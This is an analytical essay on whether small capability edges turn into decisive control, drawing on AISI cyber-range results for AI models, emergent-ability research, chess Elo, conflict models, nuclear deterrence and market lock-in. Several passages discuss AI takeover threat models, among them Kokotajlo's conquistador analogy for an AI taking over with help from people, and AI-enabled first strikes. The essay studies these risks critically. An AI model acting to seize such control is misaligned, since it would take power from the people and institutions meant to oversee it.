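The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and ends with full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was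 the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts.

A month later, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It had also finished a second simulated attack, which the early version had never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

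By the summer, models from several developers could do it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best results were 6 and 7 completions in 10 attempts.

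These figures allow a rough check on the formula. If each run ended at its first failure and every step were equally hard, the average number of steps would determine the reliability per step, which in turn would determine the share of runs that finish.

| System | Average steps, of 32 | Runs finished | Finishes the formula implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | about 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 2 or 3 |
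| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 4 or 5 |
| Most capable US models, mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | about 8 |

Every system finished less often than the formula implies. With only ten runs each, any one system's shortfall could be luck, and the models could retry until they used up a fixed computation budget. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if some steps were harder than others and many runs got stuck at the same hard step.

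AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify), kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says one can't tell from the record of steps alone whether a model lacked the skill for one particular step or the ability to sustain a long task. If one skill is missing, a later model that gains it might suddenly finish nearly every time, whereas if small errors are adding up, finishing rates should climb more gradually.

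GLM-5.2's results are also some evidence that errors add up. On short, separate tasks it did about as well as Opus 4.6, but in the 32-step attack it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. A weakness that hardly shows in a single task could leave a model several steps behind in a long chain. AISI treats the attack comparison as the weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

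The 32-step network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a system with a true success rate of 78 percent would do the same about one time in twenty,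 but its success rate is far above zero.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution about the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and the network was small and had no real users. A configuration error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, which probably made the task easier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

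The two successful models both had perfect scores, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A pass-or-fail score doesn't show progress made before the first pass or after every run passes.

### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have debated such jumps for several years, mostly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of "emergent abilities" to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if models below a certain size do no better than chance and larger ones do far better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some programming tasks. If abilities do appear this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a skill that earlier models had shown no sign of.

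Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit sums and gives a mark only when every digit is right. As accuracy on each digit rises from 80 percent to 90, 95 and 99, the share of correct answers rises from 11 percent to 35, 60 and 90, as in the 32-step calculation. Scoring the model on the probability it gives to each correct digit would show smooth improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous scores, they found mostly smooth curves, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). They allowed that some discontinuities might be real.

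Several later papers found jumps that remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions at successive points in their training. It measured accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. All three began to improve when the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level, so the threshold was not caused by the choice of score. But a curve that is flat and then starts to climb is less alarming than one that leaps, because a developer can still watch it climb.

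*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that the jumps do not "evaporate" under other scores, and lists modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation among the tasks where they remain. It also criticises a test that counts a jump only if the gap between the best and worst results is more than 100 times the median gap between one model size and the next. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the ratio would be only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

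*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models to do addition many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The results fell into separate clusters, even though the score for each model, its error on the worst single piece of the answer, was a continuous measure. The average over many runs could therefore rise smoothly even though each run either gains the ability or doesn't.

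*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, which summarised Schaeffer's argument, also reports abrupt changes in a small model. Several continuous statistics shifted at the same moment, including word length and vocabulary. These two describe the model's text and are weak evidence of whether it can do anything useful.

On this evidence, some jumps come from how results are scored and others from training. It is hard to tell how common the jumps from training are in the largest current models, because small models and models trained only on addition may not be a good guide to them.

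The dispute over whether AI abilities really jump matters less than it might seem for the question of who ends up in control. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a model's underlying skill may grow smoothly while an all-or-nothing score jumps, and they treated the jump as an artefact of the score. But if the real-world outcome is also all or nothing, the all-or-nothing score is the accurate one. For example, a thief who has nine digits of a ten-digit combination still can't open the safe. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute depends partly on what counts as mastering a task, not only on the mathematics of the score.

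Continuous scores are still better for forecasting. The owner of a safe would want to know that a thief had gone from getting five digits of the combination right to getting nine. Also, not every outcome is all or nothing. A translation with one wrong word is usually still useful, and an intruder who gets halfway through a company's network may already have copied something valuable.

### Chess and Go

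Board games have a much longer record, with an opponent in place of a list of steps. The Elo ratings that Kokotajlo applied to armies come from chess, where a formula turns two players' ratings into an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

A player's average score depends only on the difference in ratings. A player 200 points below the opponent scores 0.24 a game, equal players score 0.5 each, and a player 200 points ahead scores 0.76.

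AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, in 1957, at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, though the source for that figure is weak. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2851, the best human rating at the time. Crossing the human range took about 49 years, at an average of 43 points a year. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which has a program overtaking humans a year earlier, gives the leading program of 1984 a rating of 1631. Using that figure, the average gain was about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 from then until 2006. The best program of 2020 was rated 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka.

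For most of this time, the best human players would not have noticed the programs improving. By the formula, the 1957 program would score one point in about 130,000 games against a player with Kasparov's 2006 rating, and the 1984 program one point in about 1,100, so both were hopeless opponents. But at 43 points a year, a program takes only a little over nine years to go from 200 points below the best human to 200 above, which raises its expected score from 0.24 to 0.76 a game. A player with the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's 2882, would score about 0.02 a game against the 2020 program.

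An improving program goes from losing to winning more abruptly in matches than in single games. Ignoring draws, the 100-point rating advantage that wins 64 percent of single games wins 75 percent of best-of-five matches and over 99 percent of hundred-game matches. In a hundred-game match, a program improving at the average rate would go from almost certain defeat to almost certain victory in less than five years. A short match is much weaker evidence of who is stronger. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, nine years before any program had a higher rating than the best human, and AI Impacts warns against reading that match as proof that Deep Blue was the better player.

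Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that they were already better than human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017. The last stage was much faster than in chess. In January 2016, one of the strongest programs outside Google's DeepMind briefly ranked 7 dan on an online server, near the top of the amateur scale (Future of Life Institute, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a professional the previous October, the first time a computer had done so in an even game. It beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, in May 2017, 19 months after its first win against a professional (Future Timeline, 2017).

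Grace notes that a version of AlphaGo from October 2017 beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 360 points in five months, a gain that would take more than eight years at the average pace in chess. The Future of Life Institute article stresses how much AlphaGo's strength depended on its hardware, so part of its lead over other programs came from spending that their developers could not match. Because progress in Go sped up at the end, Go is a poorer example than chess of steady progress producing a sudden result.

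Testers now apply similar mathematics to AI models, with tasks in place of opponents. On the scale that UK AISI and CAISI use for hacking skills, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, as gaining 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning a game. A model that solves a given task 9 percent of the time will solve it half the time after gaining 400 points, and 91 percent of the time after gaining 400 more. An average over many tasks hides these changes, because models solve easy tasks years before hard ones and the average rises gradually. Predicting when models will solve a particular task requires knowing its difficulty on the same scale. Nobody has yet worked out that difficulty for defeating a well-staffed security team, let alone a government.

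## When does a small advantage decide a military conflict?

Economists who study conflict use a formula much like the one for chess ratings, except that it starts from the resources each side commits. Gordon Tullock devised it for lobbyists competing over a government favour, and Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discussed it for battles, strikes, lawsuits and election campaigns. If the two sides have strengths A and B, the first side wins with probability

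p = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m is called the decisiveness of the contest, a term from *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000). *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) relates it to luck. Suppose each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. When m is low, the random factors vary widely, and at m = 0 the contest is a coin toss. As m grows, luck matters less, until the stronger side wins every time.

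| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 10% edge | Time to go from a 4% chance to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | nearly 3 years |
| 2 | 55% | 17 months |
| 10 | 72% | 3½ months |
| 30 | 95% | 5 weeks |

The last column describes a side that doubles its strength every four months while its rival's strength stays constant. At m = 30, the growing side has about a 4 percent chance of winning when it is 10 percent weaker than its rival and about a 95 percent chance when it is 10 percent stronger. It moves from one to the other in 0.29 of a doubling, or about five weeks, and its strength grows at the same rate in those weeks as in any others.

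The doubling rate is an assumption. It resembles the recent pace at which AI systems have become able to do longer tasks, but nobody has shown that military strength would grow that fast. The calculation also assumes that the rival stands still, which shortens the estimated time. If the rival doubled its own strength every five months, the same change at m = 30 would take about 25 weeks.

On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, the formula makes each doubling of strength worth about 120 × m points. The earlier example, in which a doubling of capability was worth 100 points, corresponds to an m of about 0.8. At m = 30, a doubling would be worth 3,600 points, which is more than the gap between the first chess program and the best one of 2020.

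### Ratios and differences

Under this formula, 110 tanks against 100 have the same odds as 1,100 against 1,000. Hirshleifer's alternative makes the outcome depend on the difference between the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

In the difference formula, k plays the same role as m in the ratio formula. With k = 0.04, one of the values that Hirshleifer plots, a side that commits 110 units beats a side that commits 100 about 60 percent of the time. A side that commits nothing still has a 2 percent chance against 100 units, whereas the ratio formula gives it none. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference formula suits wars in which the loser has refuges and the winner gets tired or distracted.

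The economist Ewerhart gives another reason to prefer the difference formula. According to accounts of military practice, extra troops bring growing returns while a side is outnumbered and shrinking returns once it outnumbers the enemy. The curve should therefore be steepest when the sides are equal, as it is with the difference formula. With the ratio formula at m = 2, the curve is steepest when a side has 58 percent of its enemy's strength. At m = 30 the steepest point is above 99 percent, so the objection is much weaker.

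The choice of formula matters when two rivals grow equally fast. If one always has 10 percent more than the other, its odds of winning never change under the ratio formula. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, its chance of winning is 60 percent at 110 against 100, and 96 percent three doublings later, at 880 against 800. The leader becomes a near-certain winner even though its lead in time has not grown. However, k might not stay the same while both arsenals grew eightfold. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) also fitted both formulas to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and tentatively concluded that the ratio formula fits better.

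### Lanchester's square law

Both formulas leave open why a small edge should ever be decisive. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described one mechanism, and MacKay (2006), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the derivation. Let A units fight B units in the open, with every unit able to see and aim at the enemy. Each of the first side's units destroys enemy units at a steady rate a, and each of the second side's at a rate b. The losses are then

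dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

aA² − bB² = constant

If the constant is positive, A cannot reach zero while B still has units, so the first side wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

If 1,100 units fight 1,000 of the same quality, the constant is 1,100² − 1,000² = 210,000. When the smaller side has no units left, the larger side still has √210,000, or about 458, having lost about 642. Each unit the smaller side loses weakens its fire, so the larger side keeps more of its own units and destroys the smaller side's remaining units faster. Even 1,001 units against 1,000 would win with about 45 left.

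That last result is unrealistic because it leaves out chance. Hirshleifer treats Lanchester's law as the limiting case of the ratio formula when m is infinite, since under the law the larger side always wins. Hwang points out that the equations only approximate a process in which individual shots hit or miss by chance, and that the approximation works when the armies are large and unevenly matched. With chance included, armies of 1,001 and 1,000 each have a nearly even chance of winning.

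The square also means that numbers count for more than quality. If two sides have 1,000 units each and one side's units are 10 percent more effective, that side wins with about 302 left. With 10 percent more units instead, it would have about 458 left. In MacKay's example, 2,000 units face 1,000 that are each three times as effective, and the 2,000 win with half their force intact. But if the smaller side can keep its enemy from concentrating and fight each half separately, it beats the first 1,000 with 816 units left and the second with 577.

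The law also applies only to aimed fire. When gunners can't aim at individual targets and instead fire into an area where they know the enemy is, each side's losses depend on its own density as well as the enemy's numbers, and the winner's survivors equal the difference between the two starting forces. A force of 1,100 that destroys a force of 1,000 this way has just 100 left.

### How well do real battles fit?

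Johnson (1990), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, reports that the law mostly failed when analysts tested it against historical data. The Dupuy Institute, which compiles records of battles, reports the same for tests on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. MacKay finds this unsurprising, because good records tend to describe a series of small engagements, not one continuous exchange of fire. He cites an analysis of a range of battles, which implies that fighting strength grows with numbers to the power of about 0.7. On that basis, 1,100 units would beat 1,000 and have 22 left.

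In *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977), the physicist Janice Fain tested Lanchester's idea on 60 engagements in Italy, from the landings at Salerno in September 1943 to the capture of Rome the following June. She estimated an exponent that should have been between 0, for aimed fire, and 1, for fire at an area, but got −0.59. Taken literally, that means troops become deadlier as they lose men. The ratio of the two forces was also a poor predictor of who won. Fain got a more sensible exponent by replacing headcounts with a score that took account of terrain, weather, defensive posture and sometimes morale and leadership, but she admitted that this rather distorted Lanchester's idea. She also suspected that tactics accounted for much of what was left unexplained.

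*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) found no square law in data from several air campaigns, although Lanchester had expected his law to apply to air combat. It found instead that air combat works differently for attackers and defenders.

Hwang estimated the decisiveness parameter m at about 0.70 for seventeenth-century battles and about 3.42 for 188 observations from World War II. A side with 10 percent more strength would have a 52 percent chance of winning at the first value and a 58 percent chance at the second. A side doubling its strength every four months would need about four years to go from a 4 percent chance of winning to 95 percent with m = 0.70, and about ten months with m = 3.42. These estimates do not support a threshold as sharp as m = 30.

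Even the higher figure may be too large, because the World War II estimate uses ratios of combat power that historians calculated knowing who had won. Jia and Skaperdas raise this concern but cite evidence that the hindsight bias is not severe. They add that strength and outcome influence each other, since a commander may hold troops back when clearly winning or give up when clearly losing.

A study by Rotte and Schmidt used records of battles going back to 1600. Having more troops helped a little throughout this period. Adding one to the attacker's force ratio, as in going from two to one to three to one, raised its chance of victory by about five percentage points. Better leadership raised it by about 45 points, and better technology made no measurable difference. Most of these battles were between armies with similar weapons, so we can't infer much from the last result about a side with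 weapons a generation ahead.

Decisiveness could still be higher for a war than for a battle, just as a long chess match leaves less to luck than a single game. With m = 3.42, a side with a 10 percent edge wins 58 percent of battles. If a war consisted of 25 independent battles and whoever won most of them won the war, the stronger side would win nearly 80 percent of the time, about the same as in a single contest with m = 14. Real battles are not independent, because losses carry over and both sides learn.

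### The Gulf War and HMS Dreadnought

In 1991, an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army, one of the largest in the world, in a few weeks and lost only a few hundred soldiers. Nobody could have predicted that by counting soldiers or tanks. The political scientist Stephen Biddle attributes the result to the combination of advanced coalition weapons and serious Iraqi mistakes, such as building poor defensive positions and failing to post lookouts. He argues that a competent enemy with Iraq's equipment would have inflicted much heavier losses. In his later work, as Hwang summarises it, Biddle argues that how an army uses its forces largely determines the results of modern wars, and that superior numbers can be almost irrelevant.

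If he is right, a small technical edge may help little against a competent opponent but a great deal against an incompetent one. This makes it hard to predict how large an edge would decide a conflict, because nobody knows how well an army will fight until it is fighting.

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, launched in 1906, shows how relative strength can change abruptly. It carried ten heavy guns where most battleships had four, and turbines made it faster. Guns and engines had both been improving gradually, but the combination left older battleships badly outclassed, and Britain had more of those than anyone. As an invented example, suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and another has 20. Then a new type appears that is worth ten old ones, and each navy builds three. The navies now have the equivalent of 70 and 50 old battleships, so the first has gone from twice as strong as the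 second to 1.4 times as strong.

In that example the leader loses ground. New technology can shrink a lead by making older equipment obsolete, even if it took decades to build. The actual effect on Britain was smaller than people feared, because its shipyards built the new type quickly. Britain still had more of these ships than Germany when war came in 1914. The American and Japanese navies had also been planning battleships with many heavy guns before Dreadnought appeared, much as Christiano would expect when many competitors are pursuing the same technology.

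### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo also uses the Spanish conquests in the Americas as a precedent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and he captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Kokotajlo argues that small groups with limited advantages have taken over far larger societies, so an AI system might not have to surpass humanity in everything to take over.

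Attrition cannot explain the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. Under Lanchester's square law, 500 soldiers would each have to be 10,000 times as effective as their enemies to match 50,000. Cortés had tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a longstanding enemy of the Aztecs. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, and smallpox had ravaged the city by the time he returned with his allies to besiege it. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. People also remember successful expeditions more than failures such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, of whom four survived.

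Steel weapons, horses and guns were not a small advantage either, so these cases are weak evidence of what a 10 percent edge can do. They are better evidence that a few people can take control of a society by exploiting its divisions. Kokotajlo could accept that and still be worried, since an AI system might do something similar. But then the outcome would depend mostly on how many people chose to help the AI, which the formulas leave out.

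### What blunts an edge

An army's strength on paper leaves out the people and industry that keep it fighting. Kokotajlo's comparison of 1939 Germany with the world of 1910 is an example. Germany's tanks and aircraft would have run short of fuel and spare parts, because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough of either. MacKay considers a simple case in which a unit's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops behind it. The army is then strongest with half its troops in support, and it has no fighting strength if they are all at the front.

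Defenders often have an advantage because they know the ground and have had time to prepare it. Jia and Skaperdas give a version of the ratio formula that favours one side. Suppose a defender's strength counts one and a half times. At m = 30, an attacker with a 10 percent edge then has about one chance in 10,000 of winning. But if the attacker's strength doubles every four months, it grows by half in ten weeks, enough to cancel the defender's advantage. A fixed defensive advantage therefore delays the shift in the odds but does not slow it.

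Distance adds stages to an attack, and losing any one of them ends it. *Simultaneous Battles and Sequential Battles in Bargaining Models of War* (Nakao, 2024) distinguishes wars in which an attacker can fight in two domains at once from wars in which it must win one first, such as control of the sea before a landing. If the attacker has a 72 percent chance of winning each stage, it has a 52 percent chance of winning two in a row and a 37 percent chance of winning three.

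An alliance can cancel a small advantage. A country 10 percent stronger than each of two rivals is only 55 percent as strong as both together. If decisiveness, m, is 2, its chance of winning is 55 percent against one rival and 23 percent against both. At m = 30, the chances are 95 percent and almost zero. Higher decisiveness therefore helps a country with a small lead against a single rival but hurts it against the alliance.

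The alliance has to fight together. Under the square law, a country needs more than 2,000 units to beat two rivals with 1,000 each if they combine, but only 1,415 if it can attack them one at a time. A country that doubled its strength every four months would grow from 1,100 units to 1,415 in about six weeks and to 2,000 in about three and a half months. Allies that are slow to help one another therefore lose roughly half the time they would otherwise have before it could defeat them.

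A country that wins the battles may not end up in control. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, gives the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban. The United States had unquestioned technological superiority over both, but lost after years of trying to impose its political preferences.

### Nuclear weapons

In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani described nuclear deterrence as the main limit on what a state with superior AI could do. Deterrence works because striking first is suicidal as long as both sides have second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one.

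The ratio formula gives the chance of winning but leaves out the harm the loser can do to the winner. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a war it regards as vital can threaten to escalate. Winter-Levy says that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side is willing to run the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters that Russia's leaders care about deeply. Over a wide range of relative strength, then, becoming stronger hardly improves a state's position against a nuclear-armed rival, and a 10 percent advantage matters very little.

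Lalwani lists three ways to undermine a second strike. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles that survived.

Suppose AI gave a first strike a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 missile launchers. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be 0.6 percent. For a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to be about 99.95 percent reliable against each one. Submarines are worse for the attacker because, although there are fewer of them, each matters more. With four at sea and a 95 percent chance of sinking each, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

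If "95 percent effective" means a 95 percent chance of complete success, the attacker would still accept one chance in twenty of nuclear retaliation. It would also have to trust the estimate without being able to rehearse a first strike against the real arsenal. Lalwani asks whether a president who heard that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it confidently enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 but did not launch a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate one.

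The side being targeted can also respond. Seawater blocks radar, submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another, and navies can play recordings of submarines to mislead listeners. Launchers on lorries are easier for AI to find, because it can search the satellite images that analysts don't have time to examine. But their owners can build decoys, cover roads with netting or drive faster. Many of these measures are cheap, so a state does not have to match its rival's AI to make a first strike look risky.

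Other writers think advanced AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and quotes several of its proponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He expects much better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Aztecs could not destroy Spanish cities in return, so the comparison leaves out the threat of retaliation that makes deterrence work.

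Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger if the methods work together. Suppose a first strike destroys each of 100 missiles with 95 percent probability, and missile defence stops each survivor with 90 percent probability. Each missile then has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through, and there is a 61 percent chance that none does. With either system alone, that chance would be below 1 percent. An attacker might also hack the command networks. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider this perhaps the most plausible route, since a bunker 700 metres underground still has to communicate with the missiles.

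Deterrence could also fail suddenly as tracking improved. An attacker with a 2.5 percent chance of missing each of 100 launchers would have an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. If the miss rate halved every four months, that chance would rise to 73 percent in a year. This assumes that misses are independent, but a good decoy might fool the same system repeatedly. Still, the need to destroy every launcher protects a state much less when its enemy is 99.7 percent reliable than when it is 95 percent reliable.

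The two camps disagree mainly about speed. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt, and he accepts that a very fast takeoff could leave a state's arsenal temporarily vulnerable. Even then, he expects the laws of physics and the slowness of military institutions to remain obstacles. If a country filled the ocean with sensors or built huge missile defences, its rivals would see this and have time to respond. But they might get no warning if it improved its software for analysing images it already collects.

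## When does a small advantage take a whole market?

In the simplest model of price competition, described by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883, even the smallest cost advantage can win every customer. Two firms sell identical products, either could supply the whole market, and buyers care only about price. Suppose one firm can make a bag of cement for $10.00 and the other for $9.90, and buyers want 1,000 bags a day. If the second firm charges $9.99, it sells all 1,000. If the first firm then cuts its cost by 2 percent, to $9.80, it can undercut the second and take the whole market back.

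At $9.99 the second firm earns only nine cents a bag, or $90 a day, and it can't charge more than $10 because its rival would start selling again. If the rival closes its plant and sells the land, the firm can raise its price until a newcomer would find it worthwhile to build a plant. The firm can therefore take all the sales overnight, but it gains power over buyers only when its rival can no longer come back.

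### How an early lead can lock in

In Bertrand's model, the market flips back as easily as it flipped. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied markets where a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so the market doesn't flip back. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains, for example, that a railway gets more use from a track gauge that connecting railways share. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a model in which customers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others prefer B, and nobody knows which kind will arrive next.

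Suppose half the customers value A at 10 and B at 8 when nobody uses either, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.25 to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead drifts up and down at random. But once A is nine customers ahead, its lead is worth 2.25, which is more than the 2 points by which the second group prefers B, so everyone chooses A from then on.

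On average, one technology locks in after 81 customers. Before that, A's chance of winning rises evenly with its lead, from 50 percent when the two are tied to 67 percent when A is three customers ahead and 83 percent when it is six ahead. Each customer changes that chance by less than six percentage points, including the one whose choice causes the lock-in.

Reversing the result gets harder with every sale of A. At the moment of lock-in, B could win back its natural customers by becoming slightly more than 0.25 points better. A hundred customers later, it would have to be more than 25 points better, although they originally valued it at only 10. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change such an outcome. Expectations can make lock-in worse, since a buyer who thinks A will win has a reason to choose it before it is far ahead.

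A small advantage in popularity also helps. If 55 percent of customers naturally prefer A, it has an 86 percent chance of taking the whole market. That figure is 55⁹ / (55⁹ + 45⁹), the ratio formula from the study of conflict, with decisiveness set to 9, the lead needed for lock-in. If each earlier adopter added only 0.05 to a technology's value, lock-in would need a lead of 41 and A would win more than 99.9 percent of the time. So the more popular technology nearly always wins when the benefit of following the crowd is weak, but an early run of luck can beat popularity when that benefit is strong. Arthur wrote in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, his 1983 version of the model, that small events do not always average out.

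The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook's victory over Myspace and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista as examples of companies that got ahead and dominated. These examples also show the limits of Arthur's theory of increasing returns, because Myspace, Yahoo and AltaVista were all ahead first. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the best-known case of an inferior technology locking in, the QWERTY keyboard. Companies that use their own AI to build better AI would have similar increasing returns, but we cannot tell from Arthur's model how large a lead they would need in order to dominate.

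### Why most markets do not tip

Most sellers don't offer identical products. The difference formula used for battles can describe this if price takes the place of troops and k measures how strongly buyers respond to a gap of one dollar. As invented examples, k might be 100 for bagged cement and 0.2 for restaurants. A cement seller who is ten cents cheaper would then get over 99.9 percent of the sales. The same ten-cent advantage would attract only 50.5 percent of diners to a restaurant, and a five-dollar advantage would attract 73 percent.

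Limited capacity also protects the weaker firm. If the cheaper cement firm can make only 600 bags a day, 400 buyers have to go to its rival, which can charge them more than it costs to make the cement. Prices may never settle in such a market, because the firms undercut each other until one finds it more profitable to raise its price and serve the leftover customers, and then the undercutting begins again. A company with the best AI model is in the same position as the cheaper cement firm if it doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone.

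The cost of switching suppliers delays the change. A builder who uses 100 bags a year and would lose $50 by switching won't do it to save ten cents a bag. To recover the $50 within a year, he needs a gap of 50 cents. If every builder faces the same cost, they will all switch when the gap reaches 50 cents, so the change will come later but be just as sudden. They will switch a few at a time if their costs vary widely. The same costs then protect the new supplier by discouraging builders from switching again.

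### When machines and people do the same task

An employer choosing between a person and a machine for a single task is much like one of Bertrand's buyers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models automation by assuming that a firm uses whichever produces more of the task per dollar. Suppose a clerk earning $30 an hour handles ten insurance claims in that time, at $3 each, and an AI system of the same quality costs $3.60 a claim. The paper estimates that machines have historically improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks machines perform. If the gap were exactly three points, the AI system would match the clerk's cost per claim in about six years. If the system's cost per claim halved every four months, it would match the clerk's in about one month.

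A firm that replaces a clerk with a machine as soon as the two cost the same saves nothing at first. It gains only later, as the machine gets cheaper and the clerk doesn't. Jones and Tonetti conclude that the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Work could therefore pass from people to machines while company accounts and national statistics hardly change.

Whether the clerk loses a job also depends on demand. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten. If buyers still want ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price leads people to buy several hundred a day, the firm needs more than ten workers.

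### The last task left to a person

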